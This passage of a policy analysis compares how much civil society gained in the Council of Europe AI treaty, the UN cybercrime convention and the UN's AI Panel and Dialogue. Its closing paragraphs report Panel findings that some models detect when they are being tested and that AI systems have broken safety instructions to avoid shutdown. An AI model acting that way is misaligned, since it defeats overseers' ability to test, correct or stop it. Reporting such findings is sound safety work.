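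The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended the January meeting, reports in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States proposed the group and that Canada and the United Kingdom supported it. The ICC says the committee never formally approved the proposal, although the minutes recorded it as a decision. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Euractiv report that makes the same complaint. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that Washington had pressed the secretariat and wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

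In January 2023, the committee clearly decided to keep observers out of its drafting group. Six observers, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, had asked to join the group or at least watch it. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). The ICC heard sympathetic remarks from Slovenia and Austria, but says the other countries went along with the UK and the EU after they suggested keeping the group closed. CAIDP, an AI policy research group and one of the six, later blamed non-member states for the exclusion. They were only partly responsible, since European governments could have reversed it and chose not to.

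Officials gave practical reasons for excluding civil society. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), based on interviews with participants, reports that after their positions leaked, governments wanted to work faster and speak more candidly. It also finds that the exclusion went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

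Observers still had a part in the process, which the chair described as a cycle:

1. Everyone meets in a plenary session, where observers can comment and propose wording.
2. The governments meet alone to draft.
3. Within a few days, observers receive the new text and the reasons for the changes.
4. Observers respond in writing and at the next plenary.

Observers had more access here than in many UN meetings, because they saw drafts and could suggest amendments. But Hoxtell found they had little time to comment, and confidentiality kept them from consulting their members. Some repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. Observers also could not hear which government objected to a sentence, or what it might accept instead.

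### Companies and national security in five texts

Civil society organisations cared most about whether the treaty would cover private companies and whether it would exempt national security. In a joint letter, published by ARTICLE 19 as *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP and others asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

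Comparing the AI convention's drafts with the final treaty shows when each clause changed. The first three drafts are the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) and its *Consolidated Working Draft* (2023). Another draft followed in December 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023), and the final treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

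| Text | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered, but public bodies face additional requirements | Only national defence is outside the treaty |
| January 2023 | Covered | Only national defence is outside the treaty |
| July 2023 | Scope does not distinguish between public and private | States may use security exceptions that their laws and treaties already allow |
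| December 2023 | Three options, from full coverage to "appropriate steps" | Four options, three of which exempt security activities only "if" they respect international law |
| Final treaty | States must address the risks, but choose whether to apply the treaty's detailed rules | States need not apply the treaty, "with the understanding" that they respect international law |

Civil society had a powerful ally in the European Union on whether the treaty should cover companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted them covered unless a state opted out. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had also long held that the treaty should cover private actors. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration had little authority of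 its own to regulate companies' use of AI. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the American position.

The United States had no vote on the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it could refuse to sign, and other governments thought the treaty would matter much less without it. Several EU states, including Germany and France, also preferred a weaker treaty with more members to a stronger one with fewer. A weaker treaty would change little for them at home, because the EU's AI Act would bind their companies anyway.

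Under the final text, every party must address the risks from private companies and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or through "other appropriate measures". This is slightly stronger than the "opt-in" for companies that Hoxtell describes. According to Hoxtell, the Commission secured the requirement to make this declaration, so even the part closest to civil society's demand had government backing.

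Companies had the same observer access but used it sparingly. Meta and Microsoft attended, but Hoxtell found that the private sector soon realised the treaty would create few direct obligations for it. Company attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Companies got most of what they wanted because it suited the governments with the most leverage, so their influence is as hard to prove as civil society's.

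On national security, the United States and the EU switched sides. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, Hoxtell reports, so that governments that disregard human rights could not join the treaty and then excuse their abuses as security measures. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states were insisting on a national security exemption in the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way. A joint statement by civil society groups, published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), had called for the treaty to contain no exemption at all.

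Hoxtell credits civil society with one victory here, the condition that exempt activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions. That victory looks smaller beside the December draft, which already contained an option with nearly the same wording. That option covered only "essential" security interests and applied "if" the condition was met, so a government whose intelligence agency broke human rights law could lose the exemption. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding", which lets a government assume that its agency complies. Civil society may well have helped to get human rights into the clause, but so might the United States, and governments weakened the wording in the final round.

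### What civil society gained from the AI treaty

Hoxtell also credits civil society organisations with Article 16, which requires states to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first draft of June 2022 already had a chapter on such assessments. In December 2023 the whole article was in square brackets because governments had not yet agreed on it. The organisations may have helped to save or improve the article during the closed drafting, but they did not introduce it then. They could have influenced it earlier, when the advisory committee's working groups were open to them.

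The other gain Hoxtell names is language in the Explanatory Report, the treaty's official guide, on topics such as environmental impact assessments. Courts may consult this guide, but it does not bind states as an article would. The December draft had an article on protecting health and, in brackets, the environment. The final treaty has no such article, though its preamble mentions both.

An official told Hoxtell that civil society's arguments had influenced governments' positions and some of the wording. The admission is credible coming from a government, but the official did not identify a clause that would have been different without those arguments.

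The clearest evidence on access comes from the removal of a list of banned uses from the draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention. The June 2022 draft would have banned certain kinds of social scoring and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions. Civil society groups sent comments on that draft, and some spoke about it at the September plenary. The article containing the bans had been removed by 6 January 2023. The closed group had not yet started on the treaty's substance, so the fact that it was closed cannot explain the removal. At the September plenary, with observers present, some delegations had already suggested focusing on the public sector, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session.

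The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty was not yet in force in mid-June, when Albania signed, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Governments weakened the clause on companies to get the United States to join, but Hoxtell considers the United States, which signed in 2024, highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

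### A more open room at the UN

The UN cybercrime convention began as a Russian proposal. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on it. The United States and the European Union voted against it because they preferred the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime and feared that a new treaty would help governments control speech online. Rights groups shared that fear, so from the start they agreed with many of the governments they were lobbying.

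General Assembly Resolution 75/282 set the participation rules for the UN cybercrime negotiations in 2021. Organisations with consultative status could register directly. Others had to be on a list that the chair sent to governments for objections, and the negotiating committee made the final decision. (Single governments vetoed many applicants in the talks on state behaviour in cyberspace, but those were a separate process.) Admitted organisations could attend the plenary sessions, speak when time allowed and submit proposals. The chair also held five consultations with them between the formal sessions.

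Outsiders at the cybercrime talks could therefore hear governments argue over drafts, which observers at the AI convention talks could not. But governments negotiated many of the hardest clauses in informal meetings that excluded outsiders, particularly towards the end.

Rights groups and technology companies formed an unusual alliance to limit the treaty to a short list of computer crimes. In 2021 the CyberPeace Institute and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, whose members include Microsoft, published a joint manifesto in which they called for a narrow treaty with strong human rights protections. Human Rights Watch, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, campaigned for similar changes. The rights groups worried about journalists, dissidents and minorities, while companies worried about secret demands for customers' data, conflicting laws and the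 prosecution of researchers who look for security flaws.

### Safeguards and defeats in the cybercrime convention

Governments dropped several of the most worrying proposals. A compiled draft from late 2022 contained offences related to extremism and to inciting "subversive" activities, which some governments could have used against political opponents. The next draft, from mid-2023, omitted these offences. The final convention mainly criminalises attacks on computer systems, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

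The final text also contains several safeguards:

- **Article 6** requires states to respect human rights when they apply the convention, and rules out reading it as permission to suppress freedoms such as expression and assembly.
- **Article 24** subjects investigative powers to proportionality and, as appropriate under domestic law, to independent review and a right to a remedy.
- **Article 40** lets a state refuse legal assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinions, among other grounds.
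- **Article 53** encourages states to recognise the work of legitimate security researchers, within the limits of domestic law.

Governments had strong reasons of their own to support most of these safeguards. Article 24 builds on the Budapest Convention, which many of them had already joined. Canada, backed by dozens of states, had proposed the language in Article 6 against using the treaty for repression. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran asked for a vote to delete that paragraph and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Civil society had demanded such safeguards for years and may have made governments more determined to keep them, but Canada and the European Union would probably have kept them without that pressure.

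Article 53 is the most plausible gain for outsiders, though a weak one. Researchers and companies had campaigned on its subject, which was not a priority for most governments. Campaigners had asked for a binding exemption for good-faith research, but the convention only lets states require dishonest intent before they prosecute someone for illegal access to a computer.

The alliance lost on its main demand, a narrow scope. States can use the convention to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it has nothing to do with hacking. If a country punishes insulting its president with up to five years in prison, its police could ask another country for a critic's emails. The other country could refuse because insulting a president is not a crime there, or because the request is political, but the convention does not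 require it to. The option to refuse would be of little use to the critic if both governments were repressive. Campaigners also failed to make prior approval by a judge mandatory or to remove powers to intercept communications in real time.

Supporters of the UN convention have a serious case. Ransomware groups often attack hospitals and companies from abroad, and the evidence may be on a server in a third country and disappear within days. The Budapest Convention has about 80 parties, and many developing countries had no part in writing it. The UN convention offers them a 24-hour network of contacts, faster preservation of data and technical help. Supporters also argue that police need electronic evidence to investigate murder or trafficking as much as hacking, and that governments already share such evidence under agreements with fewer human rights conditions.

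Murder and trafficking are good reasons to look beyond hacking, but the four-year threshold also covers any act a government chooses to punish severely. A fixed list of crimes that nearly all countries recognise could have met much of the need with less risk.

The General Assembly adopted the UN cybercrime convention without a vote on 24 December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed it, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

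### Would more access have changed either treaty?

The same question applies to both treaties: would governments have written the clause anyway?

| Treaty | Clause or demand | Result | Who probably caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Impact assessments | Included | Already in the first draft; civil society may have helped keep it |
| AI | Coverage of companies | Each state chooses how | The United States won the choice, the EU the duty to declare it |
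| AI | Human rights condition on security | Included, but weakened | Possibly civil society, with the United States on the same side |
| AI | List of banned uses | Dropped before closed drafting on substance | Chair and secretariat, after comments from delegations |
| Cybercrime | Extremism offences | Dropped | Mainly opposing governments, supported by civil society |
| Cybercrime | No use of the treaty for repression | Included | Mainly Canada and its allies |
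| Cybercrime | Protection for security researchers | Encouragement only | Probably researchers and companies |
| Cybercrime | Sharing evidence only for computer crimes | Rejected | Governments that wanted evidence of other crimes |

Civil society does not seem to have gained clearly more in the negotiation that gave it more access. In both negotiations, its most plausible gains were in wording and safeguards, and it lost on scope, where governments had strong interests. It probably had some influence on both texts, but no major clause in either can confidently be traced to it alone.

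More access would probably have changed the AI treaty only a little. The American position on companies depended on Congress, and the EU's position on national security depended on its member states, so an observer in Strasbourg could not have changed either by argument. Civil society lost on both clauses even though a major power supported it on each. An observer in the drafting group might have noticed when "if" became "with the understanding" and asked a friendly delegation to object. That could have changed the clause significantly, though governments would very likely have kept some exemption.

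In the cybercrime talks, seats in the informal meetings might have helped campaigners strengthen the safeguards or the clause on researchers, but probably would not have narrowed the treaty's scope. Governments had heard the objections from rights groups, security experts and some of the world's largest technology companies for more than two years. Many still wanted a broad scope because it would help them obtain electronic evidence.

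This suggests that access helps less once governments have fixed their positions, but two cases cannot establish that, because the talks differed in much more than access. The Council of Europe brought together mostly like-minded democracies, whereas the UN talks included governments that wanted to criminalise dissent. Civil society wanted a broad AI treaty but a narrow cybercrime treaty, so a wider scope was a success in one and a defeat in the other. Governments at the UN could also decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, which gave a determined minority less power to block agreement. Any of these differences could have hidden a large effect of access or made it look as if there was one.

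Access to the two negotiations differed less than the labels "closed" and "open" suggest. Observers in the AI talks received drafts and could propose wording, while observers in the cybercrime talks had to leave for some of the hardest bargaining. Governments chose these rules, and they may exclude outsiders where they expect them to be effective, in which case access would have mattered most in the closed talks.

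Comparing clauses within one negotiation would be a better test of whether access mattered, because the governments and the voting rule stay the same. The list of banned uses is a useful example because it disappeared before the closed group started on the substance. But governments tend to save their hardest disputes for private meetings, so civil society might lose more often in them even if its absence made no difference. A researcher would need the minutes of the private meetings and a set of about equally contentious clauses, some drafted with observers present and some without.

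## What did civil society gain from the UN's new AI bodies?

The Council of Europe's AI talks and the UN cybercrime talks each ended in a treaty, so civil society's gains there were clauses. The UN's Panel and Dialogue have not produced a binding text, but organisations could still make gains in the rules governments wrote for the two bodies, the way the first Dialogue ran in Geneva, and the co-chairs' summary. They gained most on access and general principles, and there is little sign that they won the specific obligations they asked for.

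### How the design took shape

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General appointed 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a new policy dialogue, and the Global Digital Compact acted on the recommendation. The United Nations traces the Dialogue to both documents. The report came out on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Compact, so it was too late to change much in the Compact's text. But the body had discussed its ideas in public since publishing an interim report in December 2023.

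In the Compact, governments promised a Panel and a Dialogue but left the details to later talks led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. Those talks produced Resolution 79/325. Comparing the three texts shows roughly when each feature of the design appeared.

| | Advisory body's report (September 2024) | Compact (September 2024) | Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel's independence | Independent experts who serve in a personal capacity | "Independent" is in the Panel's name, and the Panel must be multidisciplinary and geographically balanced | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with limits on shared nationality and affiliation; the General Assembly appoints them |
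| What the Dialogue covers | Good practice that furthers human rights, compatible rules, serious AI incidents, and the Panel's reports | AI governance, without a list of subjects | Seven subjects, including safety and human rights; incidents are not on the list, and military uses are excluded |
| Outside organisations | Governments and stakeholders take part together | The Dialogue involves "all relevant stakeholders" | The same phrase, but only governments agree on the common understandings |

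Civil society has most reason to welcome the Dialogue's inclusion of human rights and its openness to outsiders. The advisory body's report had included both before governments began negotiating Resolution 79/325. Human rights were also prominent in the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and governments adopted by consensus in March 2024. Governments would therefore probably have included human rights in Resolution 79/325 without a campaign in 2025. Civil society may have had some influence earlier, through its members on the advisory body, although the Secretary-General chose them and they did not negotiate for governments.

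The advisory body wanted governments to voluntarily share information about AI incidents serious enough to overwhelm a state agency. Resolution 79/325 left this useful idea out of its list of subjects for the Dialogue, and several organisations were asking for shared incident reporting again in 2026.

The three finished texts show when an idea first appeared, but not who pushed for it. To credit an organisation with a phrase, a researcher would have to trace the phrase through the drafts of 2024 and 2025. Until someone does that, the claim that campaigners won the human rights language is plausible but unproven.

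Governments also had their own reasons to want an open, universal forum. According to CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue valued the UN's legitimacy because the UN is the only platform where every country can help shape global rules. A forum that relies on its legitimacy benefits from having many kinds of participants, so these governments had reason to invite outside organisations even if none had asked.

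However, governments do not always open UN processes this widely. In the same year as the first Dialogue, individual governments vetoed more than half of the applicants to the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism. The Dialogue had no such veto in 2026, which was a real gain in access for organisations without consultative status. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Dialogue takes no decisions and excludes military matters, so governments risked less by letting critics in.

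### What the consultations changed

From January 2026, the UN consulted governments and outside organisations in thematic and regional meetings, some of them online. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), two researchers at Digital Futures Lab, report that civil society sent the largest share of the 1,532 written submissions, and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. They do not give a percentage for civil society. If the UN sorted submissions into five groups (governments, companies, civil society, academia and the technical community), the largest group could have sent as few as 307, or just over a fifth.

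In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the technology news site IT-Online. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

The United Nations describes inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". By that standard, the consultations had a modest effect on the agenda. The co-chairs took all seven subjects from Resolution 79/325, and the UN says the subjects were grouped into four clusters because of feedback from governments. Civil society organisations may have had more influence on the subtopics and guiding questions, which the UN developed with governments, its own agencies and stakeholders.

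An outcome can match what submissions asked for even when they did not influence it. For example, more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue after July, but governments had already arranged a second meeting in New York in Resolution 79/325, almost a year earlier.

### Attendance, visas and speaker lists

Published figures for attendance in Geneva vary, and they don't show how many participants worked for civil society organisations. The United Nations reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, as does CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. EJIL: Talk! also reports more than 4,200 and cites the UN's FAQ, so the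 UN may have revised its number. Alternatively, one total might count people who registered and the other people who attended.

Five civil society coalitions assessed the meeting in a joint report, published as Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions were MAP-AI (a joint project of CCG and GNI), the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and civil society groups from the Gender in Digital Coalition. They thanked the co-chairs for bringing in a wide range of stakeholders, but complained that organisations had few chances to deal directly with governments. They also found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, and that human rights came up much more in some discussions than in others.

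Some of the coalitions' complaints were about basic organisation. They asked the UN to tell speakers when it puts them on the speaker list, to confirm their places, and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. This suggests that some speakers learned of their slots late or not at all, which may help explain why eight outside organisations did not come to the stage when the chairs of the first thematic discussion called them.

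The coalitions also asked for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had warned that meetings in Geneva and New York could create travel, cost and visa barriers for some participants. The UN used voluntary contributions from two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry to pay for selected participants from developing countries to attend. But this funding does not help people who cannot get a visa, and the 2027 meeting will require a US visa.

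A few organisations had much better access than a three-minute speaking slot. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international digital rights network, gave a keynote address in the plenary session for all groups on 7 July (Chima 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*). The Global Network Initiative records that the co-chairs also spoke at a MAP-AI session at the UN's Geneva headquarters after the Dialogue. That meeting may have mattered more than a speech, because the co-chairs still had to write their summary.

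### What organisations asked for before Geneva

The joint report came out on 27 July, almost three weeks after the Dialogue ended, according to Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). This was too late to influence the meeting, but the report could have influenced the summary, which the co-chairs published six weeks later. Many of the report's requests explicitly refer to the summary.

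Several requests were much older. In March, MAP-AI asked the Dialogue's organisers to work closely with the UN human rights office, support practical capacity-building, and take account of the limited money of civil society and academic groups. In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) recommended a tight agenda with three priorities: "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI, standards for human oversight, and human rights due diligence. (Due diligence means looking for possible harms and dealing with them before they happen.)

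The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) asked governments to work out how to implement moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. It built on a 2021 report by the UN human rights office. The alliance also asked how the UN would select outside participants, and asked it to treat civil society separately from other "non-state stakeholders" because companies have more power and access.

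CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, instead asked for companies and other stakeholders to take part "on equal footing with governments". The two requests conflict because companies would keep their advantages in money and staff if every outside group had the same standing.

In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) asked governments to bring their rules closer together on incident reporting, liability, and when to pause or prohibit the use of an AI system. CCG and GNI proposed shared frameworks for reporting incidents, assessing effects on human rights and auditing AI systems.

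On 3 July, three days before the meeting, Global Partners Digital (2026) called on the co-chairs to include red lines in the Dialogue's official outcomes. The same day, two of the coalitions called for AI development that respects human rights and planetary limits, in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

### Checking the requests against the results

The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in a short digest:

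- AI holds great promise for sustainable development, provided people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so sustained investment and international cooperation are essential.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI.
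- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

The table compares ten requests from the joint report and earlier submissions with these four areas and with how the UN ran the Dialogue. "Adopted" means that organisations got roughly what they asked for, "echoed" means that the general idea appears without the specific measure, and "absent" means that neither appears. The full summary also records the discussions, so a request absent from the four areas may still appear in the summary as something participants raised.

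| Request | Example of an earlier request | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular attention to children | – | The third area singles out children, and the Secretary-General announced a child safety pledge | Adopted |
| A role for the UN human rights office | MAP-AI | The office helped to prepare and run the human rights discussion | Adopted |
| Broad capacity-building | MAP-AI | The second area covers technical and institutional capacity, but not human rights capacity | Mostly adopted |
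| Transparent selection of outside participants | Global South Alliance | The UN openly invited applications to co-chair thematic discussions | Partly adopted |
| Human rights impact assessments | CCG and GNI | The third area covers human rights, but no assessments | Echoed |
| Precautionary approach | – | The first area asks people to weigh opportunities against risks | Absent |
| Named prohibitions or moratoria | Global Partners Digital | Speakers called for red lines, but none of the four areas includes them | Absent |
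| Company liability | IHRB | None of the four areas mentions it | Absent |
| Environmental assessments and disclosure | APC | None of the four areas mentions them, though the Secretary-General pressed for an environmental transparency initiative | Absent |
| Separate treatment of civil society and companies | Global South Alliance | The UN still puts both under "stakeholders" | Absent |

About half of civil society's requests succeeded, going by a count of the rows, but governments and the UN had good reasons to grant those anyway. Governments themselves ranked capacity-building first. Protecting children is popular in most countries, and the Center on International Cooperation thought it stood out among the themes the co-chairs highlighted. The human rights office was an obvious choice to help lead a discussion on human rights, and it did so jointly with the World Bank, according to a United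 Nations transcript.

The open call for co-chairs is a more plausible sign of influence. The Global South Alliance and others had asked for transparent selection, and the United Nations then accepted applications from senior-level stakeholders until late May. But an open call does not show how the UN chose among the applicants. Participants at a meeting in Geneva on 8 July were still asking for clearer selection criteria, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

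The absent requests were more demanding. The coalitions wanted precaution as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. A precautionary approach generally means acting against a serious risk before the evidence is conclusive. The co-chairs' wording falls far short of that, because weighing opportunities against risks allows a large enough expected benefit to justify going ahead.

On prohibitions, the Global Network Initiative report gives six examples:

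- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to worse treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force
- AI that makes targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The coalitions argued, with good reason, that the General Assembly had already accepted the principle in its 2024 resolution. In that resolution, governments called on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The resolution does not name any such systems, so the coalitions were asking the co-chairs to supply examples. The four areas include neither the examples nor the principle itself, even though every government had accepted it two years earlier.

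The request on liability was also specific. The coalitions wanted international cooperation on how to trace a harm back to a design choice, make companies' risk management public, and divide responsibility among the firms that build, adapt and use an AI system. They sensibly pointed out that the Panel had questioned whether existing liability rules were adequate, but the four areas do not include this request either.

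Most of the coalitions' nine procedural recommendations concern the 2027 meeting, so it is too early to judge them. Besides help with visas and speaker lists, the coalitions asked for regional and online consultations, better funding for the UN's human rights bodies, and a way for people who cannot attend or speak to contribute. They also want the 2027 co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting for governments and stakeholders, and use it to refine the agenda.

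### Why the principles survived and the obligations did not

The four areas also leave out some subjects that governments had assigned to the Dialogue. They clearly cover capacity gaps, the broad implications of AI, human rights and the compatibility of governance approaches. They have no clear place for safe and trustworthy AI, transparency, accountability and human oversight, or open-source software and open data. The Dialogue discussed safety together with compatibility, and human rights together with accountability and oversight, but the digest includes only compatibility from the first discussion and only human rights from the second.

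These omissions matter because most groups outside government had ranked safety first. The co-chairs were listing areas of convergence, so they may have left safety out because participants disagreed about it.

Disagreement among governments about human rights may explain the overall pattern. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries. Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The most common theme was access to AI technology.

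An omission is weak evidence of opposition, though. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the group's statement does not represent everything its members want. Japan had signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI in 2025. Human rights also stayed on the co-chairs' list even though these governments had not mentioned them, so their silence did not decide what was dropped.

Measures that would oblige someone to act disappeared, including those requested by developing countries as well as by civil society. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. The co-chairs called investment "essential", but the second of their four areas contains no sum, deadline or payer. The Secretary-General pressed for a global AI fund, which is not among the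 four areas either.

This suggests that the format influenced the result more than any hostility to civil society did. The Center on International Cooperation points out that including every country gives the UN process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on substance. No government could veto a red line in the summary, but the next co-chairs must take the summary into account when they look for common understandings in 2027. Two ambassadors who wanted governments to use their summary had good reason to leave out anything likely to start a dispute.

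Civil society's own choices probably made this easier. In April, Global Partners Digital suggested three priorities, but by July the coalitions had dozens of unranked requests across four subjects. Two of their six examples of what to prohibit, lethal force and targeting, are mainly military concerns, and Resolution 79/325 excludes military uses from the Dialogue, so the co-chairs could have rejected part of the list as outside their mandate.

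Organisations also meant different things by safety. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and address harms people already suffer, such as the exploitation of workers who label data. CCG and GNI asked governments to look beyond nuclear and biological risks. The joint report includes both kinds of concern, treating deepfake abuse as a safety failure and putting biological threats on its list of prohibitions. That is a reasonable compromise, but the earlier submissions gave the co-chairs no single civil society position on safety.

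The lack of direct exchange with governments may also have done some harm. eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, reports that panellists in the human rights discussion called for concrete obligations and red lines. If government delegates had responded, the co-chairs could have recorded some evidence of agreement or disagreement, but a series of prepared statements gave them much less evidence of either.

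### Two views of what there was to win

In 2025, Chatham House was encouraged by the new bodies' inclusion of outside groups and their commitment to human rights and international law. It expected the requirement for regional and gender balance to improve representation, though not to make it equal. It also warned that the bodies lacked funding and enforcement powers and would be exposed to rivalry between the United States and China.

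Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with bringing into a meeting of governments concerns that had long circulated mainly among grassroots groups and academics, such as the concentration of power in a few companies and the harm AI does to the environment. But they see only limited value in another discussion. Researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and the UN has no legal authority to turn a dialogue about them into enforceable commitments.

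They also object to what they see as the Dialogue's assumption that more access to AI is always good. This assumption leaves out who profits from the spread of AI and whether AI works in development projects at all. In their view, participants often described harms without identifying the companies and governments responsible. The four areas of convergence fit this criticism, since none assigns a specific duty to a company.

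Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of gain. Organisations gained access and a recognised place for human rights on the agenda, but no enforceable commitment, which the Dialogue could not have given them.

Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines, and to create formal ways for evidence from affected communities to influence its findings. But a stronger Dialogue might well be less open. Governments kept observers out of the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and kept the power to veto organisations' participation in the UN's cybersecurity mechanism. They would probably control access to the Dialogue more tightly if it started writing rules.

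Civil society does not agree on how much authority it wants the UN to have. In October 2026, 80 organisations and experts endorsed APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026). They favoured several connected initiatives over a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. They asked the UN to use the Panel and the Dialogue to build agreement on a baseline set of issues grounded in human rights law. They also insisted that urgency about AI risks should not be a reason to exclude outside groups from rule-making, because those groups provide independent expertise and guard against capture by companies.

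The 2027 common understandings will be a better test of what civil society has gained, because governments will have to agree on the wording. Resolution 79/325 and the co-chairs' summary already include human rights, so omitting them from the common understandings would be a setback for civil society. If impact assessments or red lines appear, researchers will be able to compare the drafts with dated requests going back to April 2026, provided that someone keeps the drafts.

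## What openings do organisations concerned with AI safety have?

The co-chairs' four areas of convergence omit safety, but governments could still include it in their common understandings in 2027. Here, "AI safety" means preventing severe harm from the misuse of advanced AI or from loss of control over it. An example of misuse is a criminal group using a model to attack hospitals' computer networks. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it.

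Organisations that work on these risks have four main openings.

| Opening | Who decides | What outsiders can contribute | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | Its 40 experts | Research and informal advice | Next annual report due for May 2027; thematic briefs at any time |
| The second Dialogue | The co-chairs on the agenda, governments on the common understandings | Papers, speeches, and wording through a friendly government | 3–4 May 2027, then the Compact review in September |
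| AI summits | The host government | Advice to the host, research, side events | Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027 |
| National capitals | Ministers, legislators and regulators | Briefings, draft laws, campaigns | At any time |

### Where safety competes with other aims

Many governments come to the UN for access to technology. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for meaningful steps to close gaps in AI infrastructure and skills, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China warned against letting AI governance become a game for rich countries. A government with no advanced models of its own may see a proposal to restrict them as an attempt to keep it from catching up.

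The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They let a country keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop the misuse. An organisation that wants to limit the release of the most capable open models will therefore meet resistance from governments that see these models as their best route to independence.

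Safety groups and human rights groups both want independent tests and more openness from companies, but they compete for places on a short agenda, and some rights groups consider the focus on safety too narrow.

The safety and development agendas overlap where AI poses greater risks to poorer countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and that developing countries are more exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to respond. It suggests national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to build that capacity. A proposal to fund testers who work in Swahili or Bengali would serve both agendas, and would probably win more votes than one that only imposes restrictions.

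### Supplying evidence to the Panel

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its members first met. Several findings support what safety organisations have long argued. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the Panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

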